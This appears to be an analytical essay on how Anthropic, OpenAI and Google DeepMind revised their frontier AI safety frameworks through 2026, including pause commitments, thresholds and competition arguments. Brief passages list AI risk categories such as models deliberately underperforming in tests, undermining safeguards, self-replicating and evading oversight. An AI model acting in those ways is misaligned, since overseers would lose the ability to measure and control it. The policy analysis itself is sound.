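OpenAI's promise to halt development was still in force when Astra reached Critical, though OpenAI could easily satisfy it. Anthropic withdrew a similar promise in February 2026, before any of its models needed safeguards the company could not provide. By then OpenAI had cut its four levels to two, and in April 2026 Google DeepMind added a lower kind of level. The companies presented these changes as improvements. Critics, mostly writing about Anthropic, say the company weakened its promises when they were about to become burdensome.

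### Nine versions of one policy

Anthropic built its 2023 policy on conditional promises. If a model reached a certain ability, the company would apply matching safeguards, and if those were not ready, it would pause. Sarah Myers West, who helps run the AI Now Institute, a research group, described the promise in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, saying that if Anthropic came to believe it could not control its tools, "they would stop building them".

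Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels largely undefined because it could not yet tell which safeguards they would need. Anthropic later explained that it had expected some of those safeguards to be beyond any single company, and had hoped that governments would see the danger and help by the time they were needed.

| Version | Date | Main changes | Asked more or less of Anthropic? |
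|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Fixed ASLs, with a pause if safeguards were not ready | Starting point |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Capability thresholds separate from ASLs; six months between full rounds of tests instead of three; more internal review | Both |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | New threshold for help to state weapons programmes; no more promise to define each level's tests in advance | Both |
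| 2.2 | May 2025 | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders | Less |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Complete rewrite | Less protection promised, more disclosure |
| 3.1 | 2 April 2026 | Clearer threshold for automated research; a statement that Anthropic may still choose to pause | About the same |
| 3.2 | 29 April 2026 | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can order outside reviews | More |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | New wording for the novel-weapons threshold and for reports on single models | Unclear |
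| 3.4 | July 2026 | Narrower automated-research threshold; full risk reports for at least 200 employees instead of all regular-clearance staff; disclosure of every redaction | Both |

No later version seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

The first revision followed a year in which Anthropic had broken some of its own rules. Anthropic admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. It judged that the lapses had posed minimal risk, and concluded that it needed more flexible rules and better tracking of whether it followed them. It then doubled the interval between tests from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had led its staff to test often at the expense of testing thoroughly. That is a fair reason, since a rushed test can miss a dangerous ability, but the change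 also loosened a deadline that Anthropic had missed.

The same revision changed Anthropic's response to a model that could copy itself and keep running without human help. Until October 2024, this ability automatically triggered stronger safeguards. After that, it triggered only more tests and faster preparation, because Anthropic no longer thought that reaching its original threshold for the ability called for ASL-3.

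In March 2025 Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each new level by the time it built models at the level below, reasoning that abilities do not arrive in neat groups. But the promise had obliged the company to decide what would count as ASL-4 before it had a model to sell at that level. When Anthropic put ASL-3 into effect two months later, it still had no clear definition of the ASL-4 safeguards. Williams and Freund of GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the company never produced one.

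Anthropic gave several reasons for its February 2026 rewrite. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold, and the American government had not acted as the company had hoped. Some of the higher safeguards looked impossible for one company to achieve alone. RAND, an American research organisation, grades the security of model weights from 1 to 5, and says that level 5, which is meant to stop the most capable attackers, is "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined ASL-4 and ASL-5 in ways that made compliance easy, but it thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

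Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, gave another reason, according to Williams and Freund. Under the old rules, if Anthropic declared that a model had crossed a high threshold, it would have faced very costly safeguards or a pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare the crossing, which could have hidden the danger from everyone else.

### Arguments in place of lists

For future models, Anthropic now describes what a developer should be able to show, without specifying the controls. It found that listing controls in advance was "overly rigid". For known biological weapons, for example, a developer should make a strong argument that neither using nor stealing the model will make individuals or small teams significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. The developer can change its filters and access controls as long as the argument still holds.

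A developer could install every control on a fixed list and still be unsafe, because attackers might have found a way around the filters since the list was written. A developer that must instead argue that its safeguards are adequate has to address the new attack. But an auditor can check a list much more easily than an argument, because whether two people must approve access to the weights is a question of fact, while two competent reviewers may disagree about whether an argument is strong.

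Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, is an example of such an argument. Its case about misaligned models consists of eight main claims. One is that the covered models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. Another is that if a model did have such misalignment, Anthropic would be somewhat likely to prevent it from causing a catastrophe. The report also discusses the case's limitations and includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment.

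The estimated risk depends heavily on how the words are read. Suppose "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that a model has the hidden flaw, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the defences would hold against it. The chance that the model has the flaw and the defences would fail is then 0.02 × 0.4, or 0.8%. If the same words mean 5% and 50%, the chance is 2.5%, about three times as high. These numbers are invented, but both sets are reasonable readings of the words, and somebody would still have to decide whether a risk of 0.8% was acceptable.

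Anthropic also separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. The two differ most at the threshold for automated AI research. There, Anthropic recommends security at roughly RAND's level 4, which is meant to stop theft by states, and controls that would prevent even the company's chief executive from using the models to cause a catastrophe. Its own plan is to run ambitious security research, log all its critical development work, search the logs with AI, test its models' behaviour and publish the results. The company writes that it cannot commit to following the recommendations on its own.

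Anthropic sets itself public goals in a Frontier Safety Roadmap and grades its own progress. The goals are not binding, though Anthropic says it will try not to weaken them simply because it failed to meet them. One of the February goals was to launch the security research, which Anthropic had done by April. That goal was easy to meet because it only required starting a project, and the company replaced it with more detailed ones.

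Anthropic also set a more demanding goal of developing an internal method that could find at least as many serious ways around its biological and chemical filters as all the outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that an automated system achieved this in October 2026, nearly three months early, based on Anthropic's own comparison.

### Rivals as a reason to promise less

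Anthropic justifies the rewrite mainly by pointing to competition. It argues that if one developer paused to build safeguards while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The developer that paused would also lose its ability to do safety research on the most advanced models.

This argument for carrying on holds only if a company removes more risk from its rivals than it adds itself. As a rough illustration, suppose that each of three companies, left to itself, would add one percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophe. If one stops, the other two add two points between them. If it carries on and its influence halves the risk from the other two, the total is also two points (1 + 0.5 + 0.5), so carrying on is no safer than stopping. A careful company adds less risk, so it needs less influence.

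Anthropic has some evidence that it influences other developers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of Anthropic's first one, and several governments have since required such documents. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practices, but concedes that a leading company speeds up the whole field. Nobody has measured which effect is larger, so the argument depends on a guess about how rivals behave.

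A pause might also influence rivals and governments. Williams and Freund suggest that it would have been a credible sign that Anthropic took the danger seriously, and might have prompted collective action. They doubt that publishing a report that the risk was unacceptable would get the same reaction if the company released the model anyway.

Anthropic's promise had been conditional from the start. In 2023 it allowed itself to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, such as when a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help stop. The second version extended this exception to cover any rival without equivalent safeguards. By February 2026, competition shaped the whole policy. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start with strong future safeguards and lower them if rivals did not match them, but it now starts with weaker ones and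 strengthens them if rivals do the same or if it has a clear lead.

The current policy still requires Anthropic to delay development and release in two situations. In the first, Anthropic has or will soon have a model that crosses the automated-research threshold, and it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. In the second, Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk, and Anthropic has not yet matched their safeguards. The most likely situation is probably that several close competitors have uneven safeguards, which neither requirement covers. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too.

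In April 2025, OpenAI had added its own exception, which let it reduce its safeguards if a rival lacked comparable ones, provided it publicly acknowledged the change and remained more protective than the rival. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), it would also first confirm that the risks had really changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. Even with these conditions, how far OpenAI could lower its safeguards would still depend on the least careful developer.

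Google considers what its rivals do as part of its ordinary risk assessment. It reasons that releasing its own model probably adds little risk if another public model has similar abilities and few safeguards. It may also accept weaker security than it recommends if that security matches what other companies apply to similar models. Google does not attach OpenAI's special conditions to these judgements.

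All three companies could be right about their own contribution while the total risk remained high. If four companies sold equally dangerous models with weak safeguards, each could truthfully argue that withdrawing its own model would change little. For this reason, Anthropic refused in 2023 to count other companies' models. It now tries to limit the problem by promising to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the risk from other companies' models, so readers would at least learn of the danger.

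### Early warning at OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI said it removed the Low and Medium levels to streamline the scale to two thresholds, each with specific duties. Under the 2023 framework, OpenAI could release a model rated Medium without further reducing its risk. The two lower levels therefore mostly provided information, and removing them did not by itself remove a safeguard.

The lower levels that OpenAI removed had shown outsiders how a danger was growing. In February 2025 OpenAI rated deep research, an AI agent that writes reports from web sources, Medium in all four areas it then covered. Five months later it treated ChatGPT agent as High for biology. On OpenAI's later two-level scale, deep research would have been below High, like a much weaker chatbot from 2023. OpenAI had also written in February that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological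 threats. That sentence was a better warning than the label "Medium", because the label covered a wide range of abilities. But without the label, outsiders depend on OpenAI choosing to write such a sentence.

OpenAI also changed which dangers have levels. It now rates an ability only if the danger it poses is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with existing risks, and either sudden or irreversible. Five areas that don't yet meet all these conditions became "research categories", which OpenAI studies without setting thresholds. The five are long-range autonomy, deliberate underperformance in tests, self-replication, undermining safeguards, and nuclear and radiological weapons.

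OpenAI has a point, since a threshold nobody can measure is of little use. But a model that deliberately underperforms could be rated too low in every other area, and one that undermines safeguards could make a High rating less protective than it looks. The lack of a threshold is therefore more worrying for these two abilities than for the other three.

Google DeepMind added TCLs in April 2026 for harms that would be significant but less than severe. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025), in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that the company updated for the change, say the aim is to spot and evaluate less extreme risks sooner. There are two TCLs so far:

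- In the area of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, a model reaches the TCL if it gives people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of attacks causing significant harm.
- For misalignment, a model reaches the TCL if it understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google cannot rule out its significantly undermining human control.

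Google has no TCL for cyberattacks or harmful manipulation. A TCL also carries lighter duties than a CCL. Google assesses the risk that remains after its safeguards, but it requires a safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough, only at a CCL. It recommends a security level for each CCL but none for the TCLs.

The weapons TCL clearly gives earlier warning, because it sits below an existing CCL for the same danger. The misalignment TCL is harder to judge. Flynn and colleagues write that Google's earlier framework covered deceptive reasoning with exploratory CCLs. Google now covers much the same danger with a TCL, so it may have moved an existing concern into a lighter category. But those CCLs were only exploratory, whereas Google now promises regular risk assessments that include the model's use inside the company.

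Every leading model may also reach a TCL and stay there, much like what Wenham and colleagues feared would happen with an amber level for disease outbreaks. Google separately sets an "alert threshold" for each CCL, designed to flag a model that might reach the CCL before the next full assessment. When a model crosses the threshold, Google investigates, and it may reset the threshold if it finds that the model is still far from the CCL and the risk is acceptable. A reset could correct an oversensitive alarm, but repeated resets would use up the margin of safety.

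Anthropic's rewrite had a mixed effect on early warning. Outsiders know less about how the company will respond to future models, since it no longer describes escalating levels of safeguards in advance. But they should learn more about its existing models, because Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months that also covers some models it uses only internally. Williams and Freund knew of no other leading company that explained its decisions to proceed in such a structured way.

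### Did the tiers loosen as they began to bind?

*The MisAnthropic Statement* accuses Anthropic of having "quietly weakened its safety pledges" while using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. The Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, organised the statement and released it on 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Its accompanying press release, *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026), focuses on the contrast between Anthropic's safety reputation and its attempt to build AI that improves itself.

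*AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reported that more than a thousand people had signed by 24 November. *'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that they included Nobel and Turing prize winners and Guillaume Verdon, who promotes faster AI development. People with such different views agreed that Anthropic's reputation is undeserved, but their signatures are little evidence about any particular threshold.

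Anthropic published every version of its policy with a list of changes and explained the February rewrite at length, so the charge that it changed the policy quietly is mostly unfair. However, Williams and Freund think that Anthropic failed to correct people who believed its promise to pause was binding. The exception for rivals was in a footnote that few readers would have noticed.

The claim that the rewrites weakened the tiers has better support, partly because of their timing. Anthropic dropped sophisticated insiders from the threats that ASL-3 security must protect against in the same month that it first had to meet that standard. On 10 February 2026, it announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached the threshold for fully automating an entry-level researcher's work, but said that ruling this out was getting harder and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later,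 version 3.0 of its policy removed the threshold, along with the requirement to write a case about misaligned models if a model crossed it.

Despite the gap, Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 on the same day as the announcement, although its own assessment had not required one. It had promised such reports when it launched the previous model. The risk reports introduced in version 3.0 cover similar topics.

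A more innocent explanation is that a company studies a rule most closely when it is about to apply, and may then find real faults in it. That would also lead to a rewrite just before a threshold, so we can't tell from the timing alone which explanation is right. Anthropic's changes to the rule are better evidence. It could have replaced the entry-level threshold with one that was easier to measure and about as strict, but it kept only a much higher threshold, which it has also found hard to define.

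The list of dangers also became shorter. Williams and Freund note that version 3.0 dropped radiological and nuclear weapons, along with a passage about monitoring cyber abilities, and that Anthropic did not explain why. They suggest that Anthropic may have come to think these risks were unlikely to cause a catastrophe. About six months later, OpenAI confirmed its first Critical rating, in cybersecurity, for which Anthropic's policy has no threshold.

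In the AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the institute's chief AI scientist, says Anthropic is dropping the "veneer of safety" it had used to market itself. She thinks its policy was flawed from the beginning because it focused on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that chatbots already do. If she is right, restoring the 2023 policy would not fix the problem.

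Williams and Freund, speaking for themselves and not for GovAI, have mixed views of Anthropic's revised policy. They reacted badly at first, mainly because dropping the commitment to pause makes Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They became more positive after studying the details. Anthropic had not lowered any existing safeguard, and it had promised to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards where the cost was similar. They had also never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they preferred an honest policy to a promise it would not keep.

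That last point is a weaker defence than it looks. They acknowledge that the promise had increased the damage Anthropic's reputation would suffer if it released a model without adequate safeguards, and a promise can do this even if the company might break it. They also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to justify weakening their own commitments, and that Anthropic still largely evaluates its own work.

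### What happened in November 2026

Later events offer a small test of Karnofsky's point about incentives. On 10 November, Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met its automated-research threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress. It did not think its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Under the old policy, such an announcement could have forced it to provide much stronger security or stop. Perhaps it spoke more freely because it no longer faced that choice. But a company selling shares also has legal reasons to disclose its risks, so this is weak evidence.

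On 30 November Anthropic slowed down anyway. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company had delayed training its next generation of models by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and might extend the delay in January. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that it had also paused the general release of new advanced models. Anthropic was moving more than 100 employees from building models to safety and security work, in addition to dozens it had already moved.

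Amodei presented this as a voluntary step. He still called stopping or pausing AI development in general "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. But he wrote that developers needed to slow down, and that Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

The delay shows that Anthropic can slow down without a rule requiring it to. It also weakens the claim that any delay would be ruinous, since Nolan reported that the company's shares rose roughly 7% after the announcement. But six weeks is much shorter than an open-ended pause, and Anthropic decides when the delay ends.

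Amodei also proposed that the law require companies to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more powerful model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait on its own. As in the February policy, it plans to do less alone than it thinks all companies should do together.

### Repairs and reductions

Governments have also rewritten scales that worked badly, and several of these reforms both fixed the scale and weakened its requirements. A change weakens the requirements if the people responsible would have to do less about the same danger afterward.

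| Change | Fault it addressed | What it no longer required |
|---|---|---|
| INFOCON, 2006 | Defenders could not see skilled intruders | Nothing; it required more |
| HSAS to NTAS, 2011 | Vague colours that rarely changed | Standing measures for each colour |
| WHO phases, 2013 | A top phase that ignored severity | A common moment for governments to act |
| OpenAI's two levels, 2025 | Levels with almost no duties attached | Public grading of models below High |
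| OpenAI's exception for rivals, 2025 | Strict rules might restrain only careful companies | The same safeguards whatever rivals do |
| Anthropic's version 3.0, 2026 | Fixed lists of controls for models that nobody had built | A pause if safeguards are not ready |
| Google DeepMind's TCLs, 2026 | No level for less severe harms | Possibly the stronger duties of a CCL for deceptive models |

The INFOCON reform is the clearest example of a fix, because it required administrators to restore their systems on a schedule. Google DeepMind's weapons TCL is a similar but smaller fix, because it adds an assessment where none was required before.

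WHO's 2013 reform is the closest parallel to Anthropic's. WHO stopped linking its phases to national measures, much as Anthropic stopped linking its higher thresholds to fixed safeguards. But WHO was responding to problems its scale had caused in 2009, whereas Anthropic changed its higher levels before it had tried them.

The reforms also differed in who judged the old scale. Review panels that included outsiders publicly criticised WHO's phases and the American colours before they were reformed. Anthropic and OpenAI judged their own scales and approved their own changes. They may have judged correctly, but they also benefited from the changes.

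The finding that lists were "overly rigid" explains why Anthropic replaced them with arguments, but not why it dropped the pause. A developer that has to argue that its model is safe can also promise to wait if the argument fails. Anthropic still promises to wait if it is clearly ahead, but it limited the promise to protect its position among competitors. Williams and Freund largely accept that reason, but they think Anthropic could have promised more on its own, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals or board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. They expect such promises to be a relatively small burden, so the fear of falling behind is a poor reason to leave them out.
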